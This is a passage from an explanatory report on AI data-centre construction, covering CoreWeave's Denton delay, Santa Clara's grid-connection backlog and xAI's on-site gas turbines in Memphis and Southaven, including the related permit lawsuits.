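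The ratio can also fall while a company is opening data centres quickly. CoreWeave's fell from 41 to 37 percent in the September 2026 quarter because it added more than 900 megawatts of contracted power but only about 200 megawatts of active power. Without the new contracts, the ratio would have risen to 46 percent. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). CoreWeave has not said how much of that is running.

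Contracted power also included capacity that CoreWeave had not yet sold to customers. In November 2025 this was more than one gigawatt, over a third of the total.

In November 2025, chief executive Michael Intrator said CoreWeave expected to bring the "overwhelming majority" of its 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power into service within 12 to 24 months. The company expects to have more than 1.85 gigawatts active at the end of 2026, about 64 percent of the contracted total, so it will probably miss the early end of that range. It is on course for the late end, because continuing at its 2026 pace of about a gigawatt a year would bring it to almost 2.8 gigawatts by November 2027.

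### The delay at Denton

On the same call, Intrator told investors that an outside data centre developer had fallen behind schedule. An analyst asked whether the developer was Core Scientific, a former cryptocurrency company whose shareholders had rejected a $9 billion takeover by CoreWeave less than two weeks earlier. Intrator declined to discuss individual developers.

Dow Jones' *CoreWeave’s Staggering Fall From Market Grace Highlights AI Bubble Fears* (2025) identified the developer as Core Scientific and the main site as Denton, a small city north of Dallas. Core Scientific was building about 260 megawatts of computing capacity there, and CoreWeave planned to rent the chips inside to OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, heavy rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days, according to people familiar with the work. The completion date slipped by several months.

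The delays also had causes other than weather. In February 2025, Core Scientific reported that it had moved some construction dates for CoreWeave to make "design enhancements", which it said would improve GPU performance. It did not say who had requested them. *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025) also mentions an alleged transformer fire at Denton, but gives no evidence of how much delay it caused.

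A shortage of electricity does not appear to have been the problem. Denton was a bitcoin mine, and Core Scientific's strategy was to convert its mines' power supplies to AI use. Intrator said the industry had plenty of power for the next couple of years and that the difficulty was the "powered shell". Nadella had called this a "warm shell" ten days earlier, but he had also named electricity as a constraint.

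Intrator first told investors that the problem was at one data centre out of 32. Nitin Agrawal, the finance chief, corrected this to one data centre *provider*, which could mean several sites. Intrator repeated the mistake on television the next day and corrected himself after the host prompted him. CoreWeave's shares fell 16 percent that day.

CoreWeave cut its 2025 forecasts for revenue, power and capital expenditure. Particle.news' *CoreWeave Beats Q3 Revenue but Trims 2025 Outlook on Data-Center Delay* gives the earlier revenue and power figures, and Wang gives the earlier capital expenditure figure.

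| Forecast for 2025 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15bn–$5.35bn | $5.05bn–$5.15bn |
| Capital expenditure | $20bn–$23bn | $12bn–$14bn |
| Active power at year end | 900 MW | Over 850 MW |

The midpoint of CoreWeave's revenue forecast fell by $150 million, or 3 percent, which is about what 200 megawatts of its capacity would earn in a month. The loss was small because the delayed capacity would have earned money for only a short part of 2025. If contracted power stayed at 2.9 gigawatts, ending the year with 850 megawatts of active power instead of 900 would lower the ratio of active to contracted power by less than two percentage points.

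### Equipment waiting for a building

CoreWeave's capital expenditure forecast fell by $8.5 billion, or 40 percent, much further than its revenue forecast. This is because CoreWeave, unlike Microsoft, doesn't count equipment as capital expenditure until it is in service. Until then, it records the equipment as "construction in progress". The forecast could therefore fall by billions of dollars even if CoreWeave kept buying hardware as planned.

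Construction in progress rose by $2.8 billion in the September 2025 quarter, to $6.9 billion. Agrawal called the increase a direct result of the late deliveries. He said most of the amount cut from the full-year forecast would also be recorded as construction in progress, for equipment "waiting to be deployed" once the buildings were ready.

This is stronger evidence of idle hardware than Nadella's remark because it includes an amount and a cause. Neither executive said how many accelerators were waiting or where CoreWeave kept them. At Epoch AI's typical price of $30 billion per gigawatt, $2.8 billion would buy hardware drawing about 93 megawatts, or 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators. The actual number was probably lower, since construction in progress can include other equipment and building work.

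The full $8.5 billion would equip about 280 megawatts at the same price. That is slightly more than the whole Denton campus needs, and part of Denton was running by December. This rough estimate supports Agrawal's account that the delays went beyond a single data centre.

### Who paid for the delay

The affected customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so the contract kept its full term and value. CoreWeave did not name the customer, though the Denton plans suggest it was OpenAI. The delay left the customer without computing capacity it had expected to use in late 2025.

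CoreWeave was paying for hardware that was not yet earning income. It mostly buys chips with borrowed money, and by late 2026 its debt carried an average annual interest rate of 7.9 percent. At that rate, the interest on $2.8 billion of idle equipment is about $18 million a month, and the interest on $8.5 billion is about $56 million.

CoreWeave probably did not pay full rent on the unfinished buildings. Agrawal said the late deliveries had lowered its costs in the September quarter, which suggests that some data centre charges begin only when the developer hands over the space. If so, Core Scientific would have had to wait for its rent.

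Extending the contract also means that CoreWeave will rent out the chips at the original price when they are several months older. This may cost it little. In 2025 a customer renewed a contract for more than 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips at a price within 5 percent of the original. CoreWeave's management said that prices for older GPUs were 30 to 50 percent higher in the September 2026 quarter than in the previous quarter.

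### How Denton was finished

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to trace the construction.

| Date | Computing power running | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | Conversion of the bitcoin mine begins |
| May 2025 | 8 MW | First section in use |
| December 2025 | 67 MW | Capacity in three buildings |
| March 2026 | 131 MW | Northern buildings complete, first southern hall running |
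| July 2026 | 262 MW | All seven buildings running |

In January 2026 more than 16,000 GPUs were online at the site, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. If each drew as much power as a GPU in a standard Nvidia rack, together they needed less than half of the 67 megawatts available. CoreWeave was probably still installing chips in space that already had power.

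Intrator had expected to resolve the "overwhelming majority" of the delay by the end of March 2026. Half the campus was running at the start of that month, but he may still have been right, because CoreWeave may never have expected the whole campus in 2025. By March, Core Scientific was promising to finish by the middle of the year, according to Rallies' *Core Scientific Energizes 350 MW Capacity, Sees 200 MW Billing*, and it met that target. An eighth building, adding about 20 megawatts, should open by the end of May 2027.

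### Later sites

Denton is one of five campuses where CoreWeave leases a total of 590 megawatts from Core Scientific. Core Scientific (2026) told investors in July that it had largely completed four of them ahead of schedule and was charging rent on 437 megawatts. It said the fifth, an expansion in Dalton, Georgia, was on track for early 2027. That schedule came from its previous earnings call, when it said it would complete four campuses by the end of the summer. The call took place well after the Denton delay, so finishing early doesn't mean the sites met their original dates.

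In March 2026 Core Scientific had "energized" about 350 megawatts but was charging rent on only about 200. According to MarketBeat, the company calls a site energized when it has electricity and is generally within 90 days of billing, so a tenant could still wait three months to use it.

CoreWeave's totals suggest that deliveries improved during 2026. Its capital spending in the September quarter was $14.5 billion, above its forecast of $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion, because some deliveries came early. It also raised the low end of its full-year capital spending forecast to $37 billion, from $35 billion, saying it would deliver capacity to customers sooner than planned. But it left its year-end target for active power at 1.85 gigawatts. Global Data Center Hub attributes CoreWeave's higher revenue forecast to prices and the mix of contracts, since the company did not promise more active power.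 These totals don't show whether every site was on time, because early sites can offset late ones.

### The risk of relying on developers

CoreWeave mainly responds to delays by using more developers. In November 2025 it said no provider accounted for more than about 20 percent of its contracted power. Core Scientific, with 590 megawatts, had almost exactly that share, so it was probably the largest provider. By September 2026 the same 590 megawatts made up only 13 percent of contracted power. But the 437 megawatts Core Scientific was charging for in July equalled more than a quarter of CoreWeave's active power, so its current revenue still depended heavily on one landlord.

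Intrator argued that each late site will matter less as the company grows. A 260-megawatt campus equalled 44 percent of the company's active power in September 2025 and 15 percent a year later. Using many sites makes the total more predictable, but it doesn't reduce the average amount of late capacity. If ten 100-megawatt sites each have a one-in-five chance of missing a quarter, an average of 200 megawatts will be late, the same as for a single 1,000-megawatt site with the same odds. With the single site, either all 1,000 megawatts will be late or none will, while ten sites that face unrelated problems have a 97 percent chance that no more than 400 megawatts will be late.

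That protection weakens if the sites share a problem. Intrator described the supply chain difficulties as "systemic", and a shortage of electricians or switchgear could delay several developers at once.

CoreWeave has also begun to build some data centres itself, including one in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. This gives it more control and earlier warning of problems, although it has to buy from the same suppliers as its landlords. Buying Core Scientific would have had similar benefits, but would not have prevented the rain delays at Denton.

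CoreWeave would struggle to absorb long delays. In the September 2026 quarter, its interest expense was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income of $379 million. Customers are providing more of the money in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3 billion for machines already running. Much of the rest is probably for capacity that hasn't opened yet, so if a developer finishes late, those customers will have paid for computing they can't use.

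## Santa Clara: finished data centres waiting for the grid

Two developers in Santa Clara, California, had finished data centres that were waiting for power, whereas CoreWeave's landlord at Denton had a power supply but no finished building. On 10 November 2025, the day CoreWeave told investors about its delay, *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reported that the two Santa Clara buildings might sit empty for years because the local utility wasn't ready to supply them.

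### The two buildings

Digital Realty, which owns more than 300 data centres worldwide, applied in 2019 to build the first. Stack Infrastructure, a developer owned by Blue Owl, sought planning approval for the second in 2021. Both buildings have four floors. Digital Realty's covers 430,000 square feet (40,000 square metres) and Stack's covers 551,000. Each has room for 48 megawatts of computing equipment, less than half as much as one building at Abilene. With racks of 100 to 130 kilowatts, 48 megawatts is enough for 27,000 to 35,000 accelerators, though both developers mainly wanted cloud customers who pay more to be close to their users.

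Both developers planned to start with a small part of the full supply. Stack Infrastructure (2024) advertised 12 megawatts for immediate lease, and the first stage of Digital Realty's building was to have 8 megawatts, according to datacenterHawk's *Digital Realty · SJC37*. datacenterHawk also described the project as speculative, meaning that Digital Realty was building without a signed tenant. Neither company would discuss leasing with Bloomberg. The buildings may have been empty partly because few tenants want a sixth or a quarter of a data centre with no firm date for the rest. A general lack of demand is an unlikely reason, since only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.

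Digital Realty told Bloomberg that it was working to obtain the remaining power by the end of 2025. A later newspaper report, Government Technology's *Silicon Valley's AI Boom Hits a Wall*, found no equipment in the building, and the company then said only that it would open capacity "as soon as utility infrastructure allows". Stack expected more power in 2027. One Cleanview listing describes Stack's building as operating with 48 megawatts, and another describes it as planned, with 62 megawatts expected in 2028. The two sizes are probably consistent, since 48 megawatts of computing equipment needs about 62 megawatts in total at an overhead factor of 1.3. The building could also be running its first stage while it waits for the rest. Neither developer appears to have announced that its building has full power.

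Digital Realty's fully equipped US data centres cost about $13.3 million per megawatt, of which the shell accounts for 20 to 25 percent. A finished 48-megawatt shell therefore costs only $130 million to $160 million, while the accelerators to fill it would cost about $1.4 billion. A developer can afford to finish a shell early, and it risks losing tenants if power arrives before the building is ready.

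### From request to agreement

Santa Clara's city-owned utility, Silicon Valley Power, takes electricity from the surrounding high-voltage network at large substations called receiving stations. Another utility, PG&E, owns much of that network. Transformers at the receiving stations lower the voltage, and 60-kilovolt loops carry the power around the city. A large data centre connects to a loop through its own substation, which lowers the voltage again.

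A developer first tells the utility how much power it needs and when. Under Silicon Valley Power's *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2023), the developer must submit this forecast by November to join the next planning round. The utility spends about 12 months on its study, and the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, then spends at least 18 months on its own. Engineers use computer models to check whether any line would overload, whether voltage would stay within limits, and whether the network would remain stable after a failure.

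The utility also studies the physical connection. After a first review of up to three months, it spends four to six months on feasibility, at least ten on the effects on the wider network, and 12 to 18 on detailed design. The last three studies take at least 26 months in sequence, though some of the work can probably overlap with the planning round.

Developers used to receive a "will serve" letter, in effect a promise of electricity. The utility stopped issuing these in 2021, began sending letters about the limits of its system in 2022, and introduced impact studies in 2023, according to a presentation by its director, Nico Procos (2025). By then customers had asked for more than 500 megawatts on top of the 700 the city already used.

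Large customers now sign a substation agreement that increases their power supply in steps as the network grows. Procos told state lawmakers in January 2026 that the steps sometimes don't suit customers, according to the American Public Power Association. A landlord trying to sign a tenant, for example, needs to know how much power the building will have in four or five years. Silicon Valley Power's *Data Centers in the City of Santa Clara* explains that developers pay for their own substations and line extensions, plus a fee towards the wider upgrade, while customers across the state share the cost of major transmission lines.

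### Lines, substations and transformers

The most important new power line will run 12 miles from PG&E's Newark substation to Santa Clara's Northern Receiving Station. The dates below come mainly from Procos (2026), in *AI Energy Impacts*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Utility starts work on a higher demand forecast |
| March 2022 | Grid operator approves the line |
| March 2023 | Grid operator chooses LS Power to build it |
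| November 2024 | Grid operator doubles its planned capacity to 1,000 MW |
| March 2026 | State regulators authorise construction |
| May 2026 | Groundbreaking |
| June 2028 | Line due in service |

Construction accounts for only about two of the eight years. A 2.24-mile line between two receiving stations inside the city is taking nearly seven years, from the start of planning in July 2021 to expected completion in March 2028. Construction makes up about 20 months of that. Most of the earlier time went on design, permits and the right to cross other people's land.

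The utility is also rebuilding its Scott and Kifer receiving stations and upgrading the Northern one. According to Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (2025), the utility ordered transformers in January 2024. That was about 17 months before the city considered the construction contract for Scott and Kifer. Five foreign manufacturers bid to supply the transformers and no American ones did, according to Silicon Valley Power's *Tariffs & Growth*. The transformers cost about $83 million before tariffs, nearly half of the $173 million the utility had spent on materials.

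Circuit breakers, which cut off faulty equipment, have been even harder to get on time. The utility estimates lead times of 89 to 176 weeks for them, the longest being almost a year more than the 128-week average for large transformers in Wood Mackenzie's survey. Silicon Valley Power's *System Expansion Plan Update* (July 2026) lists the last breakers as due in late 2027, about six months after crews needed them.

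The work also depends on PG&E. In January 2024 Silicon Valley Power asked PG&E for technical information about the connections between their networks. In a November 2025 update, Silicon Valley Power said the answers had only "begun to trickle in". Its engineers had based their designs on assumptions about what PG&E would require, and might have to revise those designs.

Silicon Valley Power told Bloomberg that its $450 million upgrade was on schedule to finish in 2028, but in an update six days earlier the utility had given a completion date of 2029 for two of the three stations. Both dates could be right, because the utility expected to complete the new 60-kilovolt equipment by the end of 2028 and then spend several months closing out the project and demolishing the old stations.

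The cost has also risen. Procos told lawmakers the programme would cost about $570 million, although the slides for the same hearing listed "$459 million+". Neither figure appears to include LS Power's line from Newark. Silicon Valley Power estimates the cost of that line at $959 million, while state regulators set a cap of about $813 million, according to Energy Central.

Smaller projects could provide some extra capacity sooner, but several of them have slipped.

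| Project | Due date in November 2025 | Due date in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| City battery | April–June 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| PG&E equipment to control flows on a line | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Higher-capacity wires on the Northwest Loop | April–June 2026 | January–March 2027 |
| Northern Receiving Station | April–June 2028 | April–June 2028 |
| Scott Receiving Station | January–March 2029 | Mid-2029 |
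| Kifer Receiving Station | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 |

In April 2026 the utility still expected to finish the Scott station in early 2029. A second line into the Northern station, from San Jose, is due in June 2030. Procos expects the city's peak demand to grow from about 740 megawatts to 1,300 in five to ten years, so customers may wait well into the 2030s for parts of their supply.

### Why nearby power plants may not help

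California has enough electricity in most hours of the year. It has added almost 30 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, and its average demand is about 55 percent of its peak, according to Saxena (2026), in *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*. Santa Clara's difficulty is getting more of that electricity into a small area. The city uses about 37 megawatts per square mile at its peak, more than five times as much as neighbouring San Jose or Palo Alto.

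Grid operators also have to keep some transmission capacity in reserve. Suppose two 500-megawatt lines supply a city that has no power plants of its own. If one line fails, the other immediately has to carry the whole load, so the city can safely use only 500 megawatts. A new power plant at the far end of the lines doesn't raise that limit, but a third line of the same size would raise it to 1,000 megawatts.

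Even then, a building might have to wait, because its receiving station or 60-kilovolt loop could already be full. Voltage can also be a constraint. Procos said that a line failure as far away as Alberta, Canada, can cause a voltage drop in Santa Clara, so the utility can't approve a data centre just because a nearby line has room.

Developers can avoid some of these limits by building elsewhere. PG&E published maps of where its network had spare capacity and steered customers away from a congested area around San Jose. About 80 percent of its applications are now in places with spare capacity, according to Saxena.

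### Waiting times in other markets

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and some of the longest waits for grid connections. In 2024 the local utility, Dominion Energy, said connecting large data centres would take one to three years longer than before, and up to seven years in some cases. Digital Realty considers three years typical for most of the United States, while JLL gives an average of four.

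Texas has attracted many of the largest AI sites, and the Abilene campus got power quickly. But Abilene is poor evidence of the typical wait in Texas, because some of its power comes from on-site gas turbines and the landowner may have requested the grid connection years before construction began.

Developers appear to be moving away from the older markets. Silicon Valley added 25 megawatts of data centre capacity in the year to June 2025, compared with 969 in Atlanta. By the first half of 2026, Atlanta had overtaken northern Virginia in construction, according to Vincent. Bobby Hollis, Stack's chief development officer, said building at the scale AI companies wanted was too slow in the established clusters. Power is part of the reason, but developers also need local approval and affordable land.

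### Why queues overstate demand

Requests to connect data centres and other very large users to PG&E's network have grown from one or two gigawatts to more than ten. Developers will not build everything they request power for. Some ask for power before they have a tenant or financing, because a site with an approved connection is valuable even if they later sell it. Others apply in several places and keep only the best offer.

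Suppose ten developers each want to build one 100-megawatt data centre, and each applies to the same five utilities. The five queues would hold 5,000 megawatts of requests for 1,000 megawatts of real projects. The utilities would have to study all 50 applications, and planners are already scarce. Chelle Izzi, PG&E's chief commercial officer, said the company couldn't hire planners fast enough.

The 40 surplus applications cause more trouble when developers withdraw them. If a utility plans a new substation for three projects and two drop out, it may have to redo its study, and the remaining developer may have to pay more of the cost. Utilities can leave other customers paying for unused equipment if they build for every request, but they may build too little if they assume most requests are speculative.

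A large deposit discourages speculative requests, but a well-funded developer can still afford to make several. Silicon Valley Power is considering stricter letters of credit, which are bank guarantees that would pay the utility if a customer left partway through an upgrade.

Texas addressed duplicate requests in Senate Bill 6, which it passed in 2025. New users of 75 megawatts or more have to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose any similar request that might lead them to change or withdraw the application. The disclosure rule probably helps planners more than the fee, which is trivial for a data centre that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

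### Federal rules for large users

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, opened six proceedings on large users in June 2026. According to Saxena, it ordered six grid operators to address how they study applications, how they treat power plants built alongside data centres, and how they prevent other customers from paying data centres' costs. The operators must also consider a class of service for customers who can reduce demand on request. All five commissioners agreed to the orders.

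The operators' responses were due in the autumn, so the orders are unlikely to have shortened many waits in 2026. Most of Texas has a separate grid that is largely outside the commission's authority, so state law matters more there.

Cost is a major issue in the proceedings. PJM, one of the six operators, serves 13 states and the District of Columbia, including northern Virginia. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The market's independent monitor attributed 46 percent of the charges from the last four auctions, or $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, to data centres. A rule that connects data centres faster could raise these charges further unless new power plants open at the same pace or the data centres use less power when demand is highest.

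### Faster connections for flexible sites

Because electricity networks are built for a few hours of very high demand, a data centre that draws less power from the grid in those hours may be able to connect before an upgrade is finished. A site can do this by delaying some computing work, moving it to another region, or running on batteries or generators. Martucci reports that developers are increasingly turning to this flexibility.

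A Duke University study found that flexible data centres could make room for over 100 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States without years of construction, according to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*. That is about nine times the 10.9 gigawatts of existing capacity that the property firm CBRE counted in the main US data centre markets in the first half of 2026.

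NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes the requirement as a 25 percent cut in power for two hours at a time, for less than 200 hours a year. Over a full 200 hours, a data centre would forgo the equivalent of 50 hours of normal electricity use, or about 0.6 percent of its annual total. Most owners would accept that reduction to open even a few months earlier.

A 25 percent cut would not by itself make room for 100 gigawatts of new data centres, because they would still draw 75 gigawatts in the busiest hour. The estimate must therefore depend on spare capacity at the peak, deeper cuts in the worst hours, or both. It is also a national total, so it doesn't show whether the lines and substations near any particular site have room.

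Santa Clara is testing a version of flexible power use that involves existing data centres as well as new ones. In April 2026, the City of Santa Clara's *Silicon Valley Power and Emerald AI Launch Pilot* (2026) announced a trial at a data centre where Nvidia runs AI workloads. When the utility signals that the grid is under strain, software from the startup Emerald AI reduces power use by slowing, delaying or moving work that its owner has marked as flexible.

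The utility's main option now is to disconnect a whole circuit. That could turn off 200 megawatts when the utility needs to shed only 50, Procos told The Silicon Valley Voice in *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand*. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said the software could let data centres expand on a system with no room for more. He cited a test at an Arizona data centre that cut power use by 25 percent for three hours.

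By a rough calculation, Santa Clara's data centres could free just enough capacity for the two empty buildings if they could all cut their power use by a quarter. Data centres account for about 55 percent of the city's electricity use, or some 400 megawatts if the share is the same at the peak, so the cut would free about 100 megawatts. The Digital Realty and Stack buildings would together need about 125 megawatts at full load, or 94 if they made the same cut. This would work only if every data centre took part, the local circuits had room, and the utility didn't need the same cuts to protect its existing customers.

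Full participation is unlikely. Google has announced about a gigawatt of flexible demand across its American data centres, but most of it comes from training AI models, which the company can delay or move. Many of Santa Clara's data centres serve customers who chose the city because they need fast responses. The landlords often don't control the computers inside, so they would need their tenants to accept interruptions.

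A reduction may also have to last longer than the three hours in the Arizona test. If a transmission line fails on a hot afternoon, the utility could need the reduction to continue until demand falls that night or crews repair the line. Procos does not expect the software to change the utility's long-term building plans. He described it as a way to "bridge the gap" until the upgrade is ready.

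## Memphis: xAI's on-site power plants

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not wait for the grid. Utilities had suggested that a connection for its first large data centre would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so it brought gas generators to Memphis, Tennessee, on trailers. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February 2026 and calls its AI arm SpaceXAI.

### The build record

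Musk has said he was told that a new data centre could take up to two years to build. xAI looked for an empty factory instead and found a former Electrolux plant in South Memphis, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to 24 April 2024 and the first 100,000 accelerators to 2 September. The interval of 131 days is close to the reported 122.

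Computing power in the table below is Epoch AI's estimate of how much electricity the computing equipment could draw. The power supply column combines Cleanview's research with turbine counts from Scientific American and from a letter to Musk by Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the US House energy committee.

| Colossus 1 | Computing power | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | None | At least 16 turbines, 105 MW |
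| September 2024 | 139 MW | Mainly mobile generators |
| Spring 2025 | 278 MW | 35 turbines, 150 MW from the grid, 168 large batteries |
| July 2025 | 340 MW | County permits 15 turbines |
| May 2026 | 340 MW | 12 turbines (198 MW), 300 MW from the grid, 119 batteries |

Grid supply grew to cover most of the site's demand within about two years. Cleanview concludes from satellite images that a second substation doubled the grid supply to 300 megawatts, and xAI then removed most of the turbines. The remaining 12 turbines bring the total supply to about 500 megawatts, slightly more than the site needs at Epoch AI's peak overhead factor of 1.4.

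Colossus 2 is much larger and had no grid power in May 2026. xAI put the accelerators in and beside an existing warehouse in Memphis and the turbines at a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The computing figures below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the accelerator counts come from SpaceX's IPO filing.

| Colossus 2 | Accelerators | Computing power | Turbines at Southaven |
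|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | None | None | None |
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 18 |
| January 2026 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 27 (495 MW) |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | Rising from 27 to 57 by 9 May |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 60 (1,445 MW) |
| July 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 69 (1,775 MW) |

Colossus 2's first cluster opened less than eight months after land clearing began, and the site reached 946 megawatts in under 16 months. A grid connection in the United States takes four years on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2 second in November 2026, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus at 1,037 megawatts.

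### Announced and observed capacity

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. 3DTested reported that satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, and Epoch AI puts the computing power at 239 megawatts that month. The turbines at Southaven could together generate only about half a gigawatt.

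The site probably passed one gigawatt in June, counting cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI expects computing power to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027, ten months after the date Musk gave.

SpaceX's financial reports have been more reliable. The company had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites add up to about 1.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI uses SpaceX's filing to date the clusters, so the two sources are not fully independent, but its calculations from cooling equipment and turbines give similar results.

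Musk also said SpaceX would have up to 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). That would require adding 8.6 gigawatts in 18 months, after the company added one gigawatt in the previous 12 months.

### How on-site generation saves time

A gas turbine works like a jet engine, except that it turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. The smaller ones fit on trailers. A data centre's owner can rent them, connect them to a gas line and run cables to the building without waiting for the utility. Batteries cover sudden changes in the chips' power demand that turbines are too slow to follow.

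Gas engines burn fuel in cylinders, as car engines do. Each produces only a few megawatts, so an owner can add capacity in small steps. Fuel cells emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, which can make permits easier to get, but they usually cost more to buy than turbines.

All three still need a steady supply of gas. Cleanview reports that only a small domestic gas line serves Colossus 2, which seems inconsistent with the size of the power plant. If the turbines turn a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, running all 440,000 accelerators would take about 290 million cubic feet of gas a day.

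### What the electricity costs

At that efficiency, and at an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. The turbines add 6.4 cents, assuming that they cost $2 million per megawatt, that the owner writes them off over five years, and that it installs 40 percent more capacity than it needs so that some turbines can stop for repairs. The July fleet at Southaven had about that much spare capacity. Maintenance adds 1.5 cents, bringing the total to about 12 cents, compared with 8 cents assumed for grid power.

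Gas delivered by truck would cost far more. Bloomberg reported that Oracle could pay four times the pipeline price in New Mexico. At that price, turbine power would cost about 24 cents.

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion to build and equip. At Epoch's typical prices, computing hardware accounted for about $28.4 billion of that. Spreading the hardware cost over five years and the rest over 25 gives about $13,600 a year for each accelerator. At an overhead factor of 1.3, each accelerator uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

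| Source of power | Electricity per accelerator, per year | Total cost per year | Extra cost as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 8 cents | $1,960 | $15,560 | None |
| Turbines, pipeline gas, 12 cents | $2,940 | $16,540 | 6% |
| Turbines, trucked gas, 24 cents | $5,880 | $19,480 | 20% |

The total leaves out interest and staff, which would make electricity's share smaller.

The extra cost is even smaller relative to what customers pay. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 accelerators at the two sites. That is about $46,000 per accelerator per year, twice what Microsoft agreed to pay Nscale. The extra $980 for turbine power is about 2 percent of that price. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to the filing quoted by Willison (2026), so Anthropic may not pay that price for long.

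Running the whole site on turbine power at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $430 million a year more than using grid power. Scientific American cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which would be at least $9.5 billion a year for Colossus 2. A company that would otherwise wait two years for electricity should therefore accept the turbines.

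But buyers cannot pay "almost any price" for electricity. At Nscale's rent of $23,000 a year, an accelerator would stop covering these costs when electricity reached about 38 cents. For older chips, that limit would be lower if their rents fell.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending in under a month. It relies on an early draft of the filing, which put the cost of the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can't include the chips, because Epoch AI's estimate with chips is about $38 million per megawatt.

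### The permit dispute

The dispute began at Colossus 1. The Shelby County Health Department said in 2024 that the temporary turbines did not need air permits. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, but that spring the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and found 35. The county granted the permit for 15 turbines in July.

That month Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the Southaven turbines would be exempt too. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. But in a new rule in January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency said it regulates even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution.

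The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April over at least 27 turbines, which it said could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Pallone cites a court exhibit that puts the potential emissions of the later, larger fleet at about 5,000 tons.

In May the NAACP asked the court to order the turbines shut down until xAI had permits and pollution controls. It argued that machines over 100 feet long and weighing 200,000 pounds were not mobile, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request.

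The US Justice Department took xAI's side in June, arguing that the lawsuit threatened AI innovation and national security. Mississippi's governor and a senior Pentagon official also supported the company, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October, Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that the department could not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026).

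On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. Over a year, the maximum would be about $45 million if the court counted one violation a day, or $1.2 billion if it counted one a day for each of the 27 turbines. Even the larger sum is less than Anthropic pays in a month under its agreement. An order to turn off the turbines would hurt SpaceX much more than the penalties.

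Residents also complain about noise. An acoustics firm estimated in March that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb. Some neighbours have filed a class action over lost sleep and falling property values. xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

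The evidence about air quality near the plant is less clear. One resident's monitors recorded fine-particle levels above the federal daily standard about a third of the time over four months, but the monitors could not measure how much of the pollution came from the turbines. SpaceXAI says that local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards and that its turbines have advanced emission controls, according to SuperTalk.

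On 30 July 2026 SpaceXAI agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines. The first units were about to reach their 12-month limit, but the agreement let 13 of them run until the end of the year because the permanent plant was late. The newest turbines can stay until July 2027. SuperTalk reports that the company had disconnected 11 turbines by the end of August.

### Replacing the temporary turbines

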